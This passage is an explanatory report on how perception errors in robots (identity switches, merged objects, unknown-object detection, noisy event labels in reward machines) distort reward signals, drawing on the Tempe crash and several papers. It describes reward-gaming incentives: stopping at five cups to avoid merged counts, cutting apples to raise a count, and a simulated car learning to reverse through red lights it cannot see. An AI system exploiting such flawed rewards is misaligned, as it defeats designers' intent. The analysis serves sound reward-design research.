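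The scores in the table are multiplied by 100, as is usual. The first two rows come from *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026), the third from *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (Inoue, Sato and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from *GateMOT* (2026).

| What the tracker follows | Test | HOTA | IDF1 | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in city streets | MOT17 | 67.0 | 82.8 | 837 |
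| Dense crowds | MOT20 | 65.7 | 80.9 | 719 |
| Dancers who look alike | DanceTrack | 73.1 | 78.0 | – |
| Athletes in similar uniforms | SportsMOT | 76.3 | 79.0 | – |
| Bees | BEE24 | 48.4 | 64.5 | 1,058 |

The switch counts are not comparable between tests because the videos differ in length and number of objects. The tests show how trackers perform with crowds and lookalikes. None involves cups on a table, where fewer things move, so the tests do not give an error rate for a kitchen robot.

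Inoue and colleagues studied what happens just before a tracker switches identities. The trackers they examined carry a numerical description of each target from frame to frame and update it from the current image. When two similar targets overlap, the update can pick up features of the neighbour. On DanceTrack, when the track that later took over the identity was already active, it was among the five that overlapped the target most in 99.1 percent of cases. A robot that gathers cups into one bin creates the same kind of overlap. A correction that subtracts the neighbour's influence raised HOTA, a measure of tracking accuracy, by only 0.38 points on average.

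A better tracking score doesn't guarantee a better reward. On a validation set, Ju and colleagues' tracker had more identity switches than the one it was built on (308 compared with 236), but the wrong identities lasted an average of 18 frames instead of 23. The shorter errors are an improvement for a persistent goal that the program checks at the end of an episode. A count of distinct cups depends on how many switches created a new identity number and how many only exchanged two existing ones, but the usual definition of a switch doesn't separate the two. *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) makes a similar point about counting people in buildings, where switches can distort the number of unique identities even if detection looks acceptable in each frame.

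The term "fragmentation" can also mislead. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of trackers, uses it for one object's history breaking into several tracks over time. In Mininger and Laird's terms, that is a misidentified anchor, since their fragmented anchors exist at the same time.

### Two cups that count as one

A merged anchor makes the count too low. The robot gains nothing from this error, but it can avoid losing reward by arranging the cups differently, so the reward favours an arrangement that nobody asked for.

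Suppose a square bin has room for nine cups in three rows of three. Neighbours in a row or column touch, while diagonal neighbours don't. The program gives one point for each cup it counts, but it counts any group of touching cups as one. The robot can put cups in the four corners and the centre without any of them touching, which earns 5 points. A sixth cup has to go in the middle of a side, where it touches two corner cups and the centre cup. The program counts those four as one object, so the perceived reward falls to 3 while the true reward rises to 6. A full bin has a true reward of 9 and a perceived reward of 1.

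The best policy under this reward is to stop at five cups and leave the rest on the table. With only two cups, the effect would be milder, because the robot would earn 2 points for keeping them apart and 1 for letting them touch. Spacing the cups out would do no harm in that case, and an observer might think the robot was being tidy.

This kind of merging happens on real equipment. When Mininger and Laird stacked foam blocks in only two colours, their perception software often mistook two blocks of the same colour for one. A robot rewarded for each block in a stack would have had an incentive to alternate the colours.

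### A second set of anchors

Mininger and Laird's remedy is to keep two sets of anchors. The tracker maintains the perceptual set from camera data, and the agent's reasoning program maintains a separate belief set, which it uses for planning. The program continually compares the two and checks for objects that have appeared, vanished, moved more than 2 centimetres or changed size by more than a fifth. When it finds a difference, it tries to determine whether the world has changed or the tracker has made an error.

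| Error | Difference between the two sets | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| False anchor | A new object appears | Waits one second, and accepts the object only if it is still there |
| Missing anchor | A known object vanishes while something blocks the view or the camera points elsewhere | Keeps the object in the belief set |
| Misidentified anchor | A known object vanishes, and a new one overlaps its old position by more than half | Gives the new anchor the old name, if their properties don't conflict |
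| Merged anchor | A known object vanishes, and more than half of its stored volume lies inside another | Treats the vanished object as still present |
| Fragmented anchors | A new object appears, more than half of it inside a known one | Merges the two anchors, unless the known object is a container |

The program also uses information about its own actions. It stops updating its estimates while the arm moves, treats an object in the gripper as moving with the gripper, and gives the tracker the object's expected position afterwards. If the arm drops a red cube, the program searches the table for a new red cube and asks a person for help if it finds none.

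Mininger and Laird tested this with a robot arm and six foam blocks. The robot had to find, for example, the heaviest block and put it in a goal area. The blocks' weights and temperatures were simulated, and the robot could learn them only by putting a block on an area marked as a scale or thermometer. If it lost track of a block's identity, it also lost the measurement and had to repeat it. After one request, the robot made five random moves and then got the same request again. The score was the number of moves it needed the second time. The ideal was one, and a run failed after 30.

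The researchers compared four versions of the agent in four set-ups, running each combination four times. In the easiest set-up, every block had its own bin. In the other three, the robot had to stack blocks. The second set-up added no further difficulty, the third let the robot see only one bin at a time, and the fourth used blocks in only two colours.

The version that relied on the tracker alone failed in every set-up, even without stacking, because the arm hid each block as it moved it. Adding knowledge of the robot's own actions was enough only for the easiest set-up. A third version, which could also reason about hidden objects, completed the task in all four set-ups but needed more moves when it saw one bin at a time or the colours were similar. The full version, which added rules for merged and fragmented anchors, did well in all four. It took 331 milliseconds of processing per arm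 movement, compared with 410 for the simplest version, perhaps because it could ignore much of the noise.

The experiment had only four runs per combination and measured the number of moves, not anchoring errors. Still, the gap between failing every time and needing only a few moves is too wide to be due to chance. The task also resembles a persistent goal, since success depended on knowing which block was which.

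A reward program that read the belief set would not reward the blue cup twice, because the cup would keep its name while hidden behind the arm. It could also keep penalising contact with a hidden vase, since the agent's spatial memory holds a model of the arm and the vase's last known position. But some of the rules that keep the cup count accurate make the penalty for hitting a vase less reliable. The one-second wait keeps false cups out of the total, but a vase that is knocked over within a second of coming into view never gets a belief anchor. The pause while the arm moves has a similar drawback, because that is when the arm is most likely to hit something.

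### When one object becomes two

The remedy assumes that two objects can't occupy the same space, that objects don't jump or vanish, and that they don't merge, split or change size. Mininger and Laird note that cutting an apple violates the last assumption. Just after the cut, the halves lie side by side where the whole apple was. The program detects a new object inside the volume of a known one, treats it as a fragment and merges the two. Once the halves are far enough apart, it registers the second one as a new object.

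A rule that gives one point for each apple on a plate would then give 1 at first and 2 later. It isn't clear which is the error, because the true reward is undefined until the designer decides whether half an apple counts as an apple. If each piece counts, a robot with a knife can raise its reward by cutting apples instead of fetching more. Mininger and Laird suggest that an agent with a model of cutting could predict the two halves, but their system had no such model. It also slowed down with more than 10 to 15 objects, and chopping one apple can easily produce that many.

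Recent trackers have the same difficulty. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations*, found that existing methods often lose an object after a change such as cutting, and built TubeletGraph, a system that recovers the missing pieces. Gardenal and colleagues then tested whether software could follow 132 separations and 124 assemblies in 50 videos. A prediction counted as correct only if it had the right timing, the right number of objects before and after, and masks that overlapped the real objects by more than half. TubeletGraph, which handles only separations, scored 12.5 out of 100 with the tracker SAM 2.1 and 3.3 with the newer SAM 3. The score fell because TubeletGraph looks for pieces only when the tracker loses an object, and SAM 3 loses objects less often.

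Gardenal and colleagues' own method scored 44.7 with SAM 2.1 and 42.5 with SAM 3. Whenever a mask breaks into pieces, the method uses a segmentation model to identify the object each piece belongs to. If a hand is only covering the middle of a pen, the model identifies the whole pen from either piece, but if the pen has come apart, it identifies a separate object for each piece. A vision-language model then checks the result against earlier frames.

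Late detection can also delay a reward. Lam, Sun and Hariharan (2026) report in *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* that SAM 2 often keeps one mask over two separating objects for several frames, so a program that relies on the masks detects the split late. Their method runs the tracker both forwards and backwards through the video, because an assembly looks like a separation in reverse. It found more than twice as many changes as earlier methods. But running backwards requires the complete recording, so a reward based on this method could be given only after the episode ends.

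## What happens when the detector meets a kind of object it was never taught?

The errors so far involved cups and vases, which the detector was trained to find. Suppose somebody now puts a glass sculpture on the table, and the detector's only classes are cup, vase and bin. Researchers call a detector with a fixed list of classes closed-set. It scores each candidate region for every class and keeps the class with the highest score. It has no output for "something else", so the program can only leave the sculpture out of its list of objects or add it under the wrong class. The sculpture might score 0.44 as a vase and 0.31 as a cup. With a threshold of 0.5, the program leaves it out, and with a threshold of 0.4, the program lists it as a second vase.

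The table shows how the sculpture then affects the reward under the rule from the first example (one point per cup in the bin, minus five for touching a vase).

| Detector's label for the sculpture | Gripper knocks it over | Robot puts it in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| None (ignored) | 0 | 0 |
| Cup | 0 | +1 |
| Vase | −5 | −5 |

The true reward is 0 in all six cases, even with perfect detection, because the reward rule covers only cups and vases. The designer would presumably want the robot to leave the sculpture alone, but it is protected only if the detector mislabels it as a vase. A better detector can bring the perceived reward closer to the true reward, but the true reward would still have no penalty that covers sculptures.

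### Ignored or mislabelled

A closed-set detector learns to find the classes on its list and to treat everything else as background. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on objects outside their known classes, sorted by how closely they resembled those classes. For detectors trained on horses and dogs, zebras and foxes counted as near. The detectors were more likely to give near objects a known label, and they mostly overlooked distant ones. By this pattern, a detector would probably label a vase-shaped sculpture as a vase and fail to detect an abstract one.

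Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, tested a detector trained on 20 classes on 15,704 objects from outside those classes. The detector placed a candidate box on 67.3 percent of the objects and gave each of those one of its 20 labels. It labelled trucks as cars 66 percent of the time. These figures include labels of any confidence, so a reward program with a confidence threshold would drop some of those labels.

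### An output for "unknown"

An open-set detector has an extra output for objects that don't belong to any class it was trained to recognize. This output is hard to train because the training images are labelled only with the known classes, so the labels don't distinguish an unfamiliar object from a patch of wall. Open-world detectors can also learn the new classes once somebody has labelled them.

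Zhang and colleagues found that this confusion can make the output almost useless. When they added a "not known" output to their detector, it labeled most unfamiliar objects correctly, but only 0.52 percent of unfamiliar objects reached the final list. The list held 100 detections per image, nearly all of them background. The median "not known" score was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unfamiliar objects, probably because an unfamiliar object can resemble a known one, as a zebra resembles a horse, while a wall resembles nothing the detector was taught. The team then trained part of the network to estimate how well a box fits an object of any kind, and ranked the detections by that estimate. This raised the share of unfamiliar objects found to 43.5 percent.

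Other recent detectors get results in the same range. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) tests a detector on images in which people have labelled all the known and unknown objects. *OOVDet* (Su, Huang and Chen, 2026) adds an "unknown" output to a detector that takes its class names from text. The table gives the share of unfamiliar objects that each system found and reported as unknown, but the tests differ too much to rank the systems.

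| Test | Found and reported as unknown |
|---|---|
| Montoya: objects similar to the known classes | about 14% |
| Montoya: objects least similar to them | about 3–9% |
| Zhang: three benchmarks made from everyday photographs | 29.8–43.5% |
| *Beyond Known Objects*: exhaustively labelled photographs | 39.2% |
| Su: 5 classes left out | 56.4% |
| Su: 40 classes left out | 27.6% |

A larger image network raised Su's result with 5 classes to 74.5 percent. Most of these detectors still miss more than half of the unfamiliar objects, which are mostly ordinary things like laptops and buses that the researchers left off the list of classes taught to the detector.

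These figures also leave out false alarms. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out that a detector can find more unknown objects by drawing more boxes, and therefore allows at most 100 per image, which is still a lot for one kitchen table. If the rule penalised contact with anything labelled unknown, the robot could lose points for touching a shadow that the detector had mistaken for an object.

The label "unknown" also provides little information for a reward rule to use, so Zhang and colleagues had their system assign each unknown object to a broader category, such as "animal" or "furniture". With 60 of 80 classes known, it chose the right category for 49.5 percent of the unknown objects it had found, or 26.7 percent of all the unknown objects in the images. A designer could use such categories to penalise contact with any ornament, though the robot would often get the category wrong.

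### Classes named in words

An open-vocabulary detector such as SAM 3 takes its classes as text, so the designer can add "glass sculpture" to the list without training anything. This helps only if the designer thought of sculptures. If the list contains just "cup", "vase" and "bin", the detector is again limited to a fixed set of classes, and Su and colleagues report that such detectors often give an unlisted object the most similar label on the list, with high confidence.

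How well the detector finds a newly named class depends on how common the class was in its training data. Detectors are usually scored by average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and runs from 0 to 100. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports a score of 41.8 on the rare classes of a large benchmark of everyday objects and 40.2 on all classes. Detectors do much worse on specialist images. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 datasets of things that seldom appear in web pictures, including factory defects and medical scans. Grounding DINO, which scored 49.2 on an earlier benchmark, scored 15.7 on this one and 2.1 on its medical images. Training it further on about ten examples of each class raised its overall score to 33.3, while small closed-set detectors with full training data reached about 55. Carion and colleagues later reported that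 SAM 3 did better than Grounding DINO when both had ten examples per class.

Detection also depends on the word used in the prompt. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tested four detectors with different names for the same class, such as "bicycle" and "bike". The gap between the best and worst wording averaged between 5.1 and 29.9 points, depending on the detector and dataset. In one picture, a detector drew the same box around someone at a food truck for the prompts "person" (confidence 0.199) and "human" (confidence 0.087). With a threshold of 0.10, a rule that penalised touching a "person" would apply there, but the same rule with the word "human" would not.

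A designer could instead prompt the detector with a generic word such as "object" to detect anything on the table. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) compares detectors on artificial objects inserted into pictures of roads. The open-vocabulary models did far better than a classical detector, which scored under 2.5 percent, but their results varied even between generic prompts with similar meanings.

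### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system was a planner that used object labels to predict movement. It was not a policy in training and had no reward, but the data show, second by second, how an unstable label can affect a program that depends on it.

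The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. To predict an object's path, it combined the object's past positions with a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using that object's past positions.

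| Seconds before impact | Label | Past positions | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet | None |
| 5.2 | Other | None, treated as a new object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Discarded | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Used | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Discarded at each change | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
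| 2.6 | Bicycle | Discarded | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Used | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Discarded | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors tracked the woman until the crash, but each time her label changed, the program had to start again from a single position, which can't show that somebody is crossing a road. When a label lasted long enough for the program to use past positions, it assigned her the wrong goal, which was to travel along the lane. In anchoring terms, each new label had much the same effect as losing an anchor and acquiring another for the same object.

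The system had a class for pedestrians, so she was not strictly a new kind of object to it, but it never labeled her as one. The NTSB notes that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Unstable labels only partly explain the crash. The system planned 1.5 seconds before impact to steer around what it treated as a stationary object, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because they were distracted by a phone, and it listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

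Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. That version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the positions alone would have helped.

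### Carrying a goal into a new model

A robot that learns to recognise sculptures has a new model of the world, but its reward rule still mentions only cups and vases. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate a goal from an old model into a new one. Let U₀ be the value that the goal assigns to each state in the old model. De Blanc's method looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state s, the probability that it corresponds to each old state t. The value of the new state is then

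U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U₀(t).

To choose φ, the method also needs a map in the other direction. With both maps, it can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The method picks the two maps that bring these predictions as close as possible to the new model's own, and does the same with the models' roles exchanged. It also compares the two models' predictions of sensor readings.

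De Blanc describes an agent in a corridor that it believes has four positions. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. A search found a map from the new positions to the old ones that matches each end with the same end, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle position maps to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other position gets 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been to stand in the old third position, the new fourth would be worth 1 and the new middle about 0.5.

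If the method were applied loosely to the table, it might match "the gripper touches the sculpture" with touching a vase at a probability of 0.7 and touching a cup at 0.3. The penalty would be 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. These probabilities would come from how the objects behave and what the sensors detect, so a valuable sculpture and a worthless one of the same shape would get the same penalty. If the old model had no concept of breaking, the sculpture might match a cup as well as a vase.

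De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It is far from usable on a camera-guided robot in a kitchen, because it works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The search also found several different solutions, and de Blanc reported the best from ten runs.

### Three default rules

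A designer who can't translate the goal can still choose a default reward for anything labelled unknown. The simplest default is zero. This never stops the robot from working, but it lets the robot break a sculpture without penalty. It can also weaken existing penalties, because the robot is no longer penalized for breaking a half-hidden vase that the detector now labels unknown. Uber's planner similarly ignored an object labelled "other" unless it was already in the car's path.

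Assuming the worst means subtracting five points for touching any unknown object. This protects the sculpture, but it can also stop the robot from cleaning up. If a paper napkin, also unknown, covers a cup, the robot loses five points for moving the napkin and earns only one for binning the cup, so it leaves both where they are. If p is the probability that an unknown object is fragile, moving it to reach one cup is worthwhile only when 5p is less than 1, or p is below 0.2. A penalty of zero assumes that p is 0 and a penalty of five assumes that it is 1, but a designer with a reasonable estimate of p could set the penalty at 5p. False alarms also put pressure on designers to weaken a cautious rule, as Uber did when it delayed the braking.

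Asking a person can give the right answer for both the napkin and the sculpture, but it takes time. If training runs for a million episodes, one in a hundred raises a question, and each answer takes ten seconds, the person will spend about 28 hours answering. Storing the answers would save most of that time if the robot could recognise the same object again. The person also has to be paying attention. In Tempe, the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

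All three defaults apply only when the detector reports the object as unknown. In the best test by Zhang and colleagues, the detector reported 43.5 percent of unfamiliar objects as unknown. At that rate, a five-point penalty for touching unfamiliar objects would average about 2.2 points per touch if the detector ignored the rest. If it labelled some of the rest as cups, the robot would earn points for putting them in the bin.

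## What happens when the reward depends on a sequence of detected events?

Most of the rules so far depend on a single moment, such as whether the gripper is touching a vase. Many tasks also require steps to happen in order. If a robot has to rinse a cup and then shelve it, it should earn nothing for shelving a dirty one, but a picture of a cup on a shelf doesn't show whether the robot rinsed it. The reward program therefore has to store the events that the perception module reports, and it stores the false reports along with the true ones.

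### A reward with a memory

Designers often write such a reward as a reward machine, which Li and colleagues define as

R = ⟨U, u₁, F, AP, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩.

U is a finite set of states of the program's memory, rather than of the world. u₁ is the starting state, and F is a set of final states that end the task. AP is a set of propositions, which are statements such as "the robot has just dug up gold". At each step, the labelling function determines which propositions are true. Given the current state and the true propositions, δᵤ returns the next state and δᵣ returns the reward.

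In Li and colleagues' main example, a mining robot on a grid has to dig up gold and then take it to a depot in the bottom left corner. The four cells on the right edge contain gold, and two cells nearer the depot contain iron pyrite, which looks like gold but is worthless. The episode ends when the robot reaches the depot.

| Current state | Robot digs up gold | Robot reaches the depot |
|---|---|---|
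| No gold yet | Change to "has gold", 0 points | End, 0 points |
| Has gold | No change, 0 points | End, 1 point |

Reaching the depot earns 1 point or nothing, depending on what happened earlier. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current situation, but they can still handle this task if the machine's state is included in that situation.

Suppose the robot digs up pyrite and the detector reports gold.

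| Step | Event | Correct state | State computed from the detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot walks to a pyrite cell | No gold yet | No gold yet |
| 2 | Robot digs, detector reports gold | No gold yet | Has gold |
| 3 | Robot walks to the depot | No gold yet | Has gold |
| 4 | Robot reaches the depot | End, 0 points | End, 1 point |

The detector made only one mistake, but the computed state was wrong for the rest of the episode because nothing moves the machine from "has gold" back to "no gold yet". A missed detection would do less harm, since the robot could dig again. The designer could let an event such as "the container is empty" move the machine back, but then a false report of that event would erase real progress.

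Even when false reports are rare, the chance of at least one grows with the length of the episode. If the detector falsely reported gold in 1 percent of steps, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

### Acting without the true labels

Li and colleagues trained their agents on correct rewards, so the robot in the table would have received 0 points. The agents did not have the true labels, so they had to estimate the machine's state using a fallible model, such as a classifier, and the policy chose its actions based partly on that estimate. After training, the policy could run without the true labels or the rewards.

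Li and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which an agent's observations do not fully reveal the situation. Here the situation is the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the world and u is the state of the machine.

They also prove that the choice of fallible model doesn't change the best possible behaviour. The model computes its output from the agent's own observations and actions, so it adds no information, though a good model can make the best behaviour much easier to learn. Access to the true labels also doesn't change the best behaviour, as long as the agent can observe the whole state of the world.

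Labels can matter when part of the world is hidden. In Li and colleagues' counterexample, the world stays in one of two equally likely hidden states. The agent earns a point at each step for choosing the action that matches the state. Without labels, it can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right at each step. If a label reveals the state after the first action, the agent can earn a point on every later step.

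### Three ways to estimate the machine's state

Li and colleagues compare three methods of estimation. The first, which they call Naive, treats the model's most likely answer as a fact and updates the machine accordingly:

ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, M(hₜ)).

Here hₜ is the history of observations and actions, M is the fallible model, and û is the estimated state. In the mine, M reports gold whenever it assigns a cell at least a 50 percent chance of containing gold. It assigns one of the pyrite cells a 60 percent chance, so a single dig there sets û to "has gold" and discards the probability.

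Independent Belief Updating (IBU) keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state of the machine. The model now gives a probability for each possible set of true propositions σ, and the new belief in state u is

ũₜ(u) = Σ ũₜ₋₁(u′) M(hₜ)(σ),

where the sum covers every pair of an earlier state u′ and a set σ that would move the machine into u. In the mine this simplifies. If b is the belief that the robot has gold, and the model gives a cell probability p of containing gold, then one dig there changes the belief to

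b + (1 − b)p.

Each dig therefore multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − b, by 1 − p. For a cell with p = 0.3, the belief after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

| Digs in the same cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief under IBU | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Correct belief | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The formula would be correct if the robot dug in different cells with unrelated contents. In a single cell, either every dig produces gold or none does, so the robot learns nothing new from a second dig. The model's errors are correlated, but IBU treats them as independent.

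Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) avoids this by having a model predict the machine's state directly from the whole history. The model can be a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, trained on histories labelled with the correct states. In the small mining example, Li and colleagues used IBU but updated the belief only on the first dig in each cell. TDM needs a new model for every reward machine, and the model may poorly predict transitions that are rare in its training data.

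Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, given some ideal model, it produces exactly the right belief for every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent can observe the whole world, but only TDM is consistent when part of the world is hidden. Naive fails because it can't represent a probability of 0.5. IBU fails because it can't use later evidence to correct an earlier update. Suppose a hidden coin lies heads or tails up for the whole episode, and heads moves the machine to a second state that it can't leave. Before the agent sees the coin, the correct belief that the machine is in the second state is 0.5. If the agent then sees tails, the belief should fall to 0, but IBU keeps it at 0.5 or more because no transition leads out of that state.

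### Digging, reversing and waiting

Li and colleagues tested the three methods in the mine and in three larger simulated environments. In Traffic Light, a car has to collect a package and drive home through an intersection. It loses points if it runs a red light, but the penalty comes only when it gets home. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses into the intersection.

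In Kitchen, a robot starts in the foyer and earns 1 point for leaving the house once the dishes, stove and rubbish are taken care of. Each chore has a one in three chance of being done already, but the robot can find out only by going into the kitchen. It loses 0.05 points for opening the kitchen door and another 0.05 for each chore it does. In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of one of 18 colours and has to touch only the pillar of that colour, then enter a portal.

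For the three larger environments, the team trained the fallible models on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with correct labels. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training the models on data from the policy as it learned, so the remaining errors came mainly from what the agent couldn't see. The comparison included an agent with access to the true labels and one that had memory but did not use the reward machine.

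| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Digs up pyrite and goes straight to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells, then goes to the depot |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and finishes the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Enters and finishes the chores |
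| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

TDM learned about as fast and as well as the agent given the true labels in all four environments. The memory-only agent made little progress in any of them.

The light was red less than half the time, so whenever the car couldn't see it, the Naive method recorded that the car had not run a red light. The car learned to exploit this by reversing. IBU instead tracked the probability that the car had run a red light, and with that information the agent learned to wait.

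In Kitchen, Naive did better than IBU, reversing their earlier order. On each step outside the kitchen, IBU treated the one in three chance that a chore was done as new evidence, so its belief that the chore had been done rose to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps. After ten steps, the belief is 98 percent for one chore and, if the errors for different chores are also independent, about 95 percent for all three. The correct figure for all three is 1 in 27, or about 4 percent. Naive also wrongly assumed that no chore was done, but this error happened to send the robot into the kitchen to check.

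The true reward did not encourage any of these failures. A robot that opened the kitchen door once and did all three chores would still earn 0.80 points, while one that left without looking would average about 0.04. The policies failed because they received a faulty belief as an input. In the mine, the learning algorithm estimated the value of an action by averaging over the machine's states, weighted by the belief, so each extra dig made a trip to the depot look more valuable. The algorithm's memory recorded whether the robot had dug in a cell but not how often, which probably made it hard to learn that the extra digs were useless.

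In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, an earlier version of this work, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) varied the size of the errors in the mine. The Naive method worked well while the errors were small but failed once an error pushed a cell's probability across 50 percent. If a worthless cell has a probability of 0.6 at full error, and the probability rises in proportion to the error, this happens at 83 percent of full error. IBU did poorly overall and usually learned to dig repeatedly in one cell. A version that counted each cell only once was much more robust, so the repeated counting was the main problem.

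A faulty belief doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. In Colour Matching, all three methods produced good policies, although only TDM estimated the machine's state accurately on recordings of random movement. The models were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counted as touched, and the trained car could avoid that uncertainty by driving closer.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer questions about images of the Traffic Light environment, without training it for the task. It was nearly as useful as their trained classifier for tracking the machine's state. Better classifiers would reduce the errors in individual labels, but they wouldn't correct IBU's repeated counting, which comes from how it combines the labels.

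If the program had also rewarded the mining robot according to the IBU belief, digging ten times in the 0.3 cell and then going to the depot would have earned 0.97 points, although the true average reward was 0.3.

### Learning the order of events from noisy reports

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) reward their agents according to beliefs. Their method, Prob-IRM, also has to learn the reward machine itself, because nobody tells the agent which events lead to success. Its purpose is to train agents with unreliable sensors, whereas some researchers propose belief-based rewards as a defence against agents that interfere with their own sensors.

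The method assumes that each event has its own sensor and that the probability of the event depends only on that sensor's output. It also assumes that the agent always knows when the task has ended and whether it succeeded, perhaps because a person is supervising. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success, −1 for irreversible failure and 0 otherwise.

Parac and colleagues use Bayes' rule to convert a sensor reading into a probability. In one of their examples, an agent looks for coffee on an office floor of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor detects 99 percent of coffee machines and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other cells. In one pass over the floor, it would average 1.98 correct alarms and 1.06 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is correct is

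1.98 / (1.98 + 1.06) = 0.65.

To learn the machine, Prob-IRM draws ten definite versions of each recorded episode, including each possible event at random according to its probability. It labels each version as a success, a failure or an unfinished attempt, based on the episode's known outcome. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, then searches for the machine with the lowest total penalty for the length of its rules and the examples it gets wrong. Ignoring a sequence that seldom appears adds little to the penalty, so ILASP can treat such a sequence as a probable sensor error.

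The agent trains with this machine while Prob-IRM compares the machine's beliefs at the end of each episode with the known outcomes. If they disagree too much on average, ILASP learns a new machine and the agent relearns its policy from scratch. Parac and colleagues note that the program could in theory alternate forever between two incomplete machines because of the trade-off between the two costs. In their example, either A or B counts as success, but a machine that accepts both would have a higher total cost than one that ignores whichever is rarer at the time.

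The reward at each step is the change in the belief that the task has succeeded, minus the change in the belief that it has failed:

rₜ = [bₜ₊₁(success) − bₜ(success)] − [bₜ₊₁(failure) − bₜ(failure)].

If later rewards count as much as earlier ones and both beliefs start at zero, these changes add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. A false detection can therefore increase the agent's reward, which could not happen in Li and colleagues' experiments. A false detection can also end an episode early, because the program stops once the combined belief in success and failure reaches 0.5.

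Prob-IRM adds a guiding reward for getting closer to success. It gives each state of the machine a value, which is the number of states minus the shortest number of transitions to success, and averages these values over the belief. The guiding reward is γ times the new average minus the old one. In the coffee task, the agent has to take coffee to an office. Success has a value of 4. "No coffee" and "has coffee" both have a value of 3, because the machine allows for coffee and office being in the same place, so both states are one transition from success. If the belief moves from certainty of "no coffee" to an even split between "has coffee" and success, the guiding reward with γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15. In tests on this task, guiding rewards sped up learning and slightly raised the final score.

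Parac and colleagues tried three tasks on office floors and three in which an agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first event could be wrong (or two sensors, in a task that could start with either coffee or mail), and its reports were correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten reward machine, though it often took longer to learn. It did worse only when the task was to visit four places in order at the 0.8 level, because of one difficult set of maps. An older method that took every sensor report as true did well on most tasks without noise and much worse with it. A recurrent network without a reward machine solved only two of the six tasks, both with the coloured balls.

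With sensors at the 0.8 level, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. If each required visit has an 80 percent chance of being reported correctly, the chance that a successful episode has every required visit reported correctly is 51 percent for three visits and 33 percent for five. Longer sequences therefore give the program fewer correctly recorded successes to learn from.

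When all the sensors in the coffee task were unreliable, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. With the handwritten machine, small chances of false detections added up over the episode and sometimes ended it early. With the machine Prob-IRM learned, the estimated probability of success rose more slowly, so episodes ended early less often.

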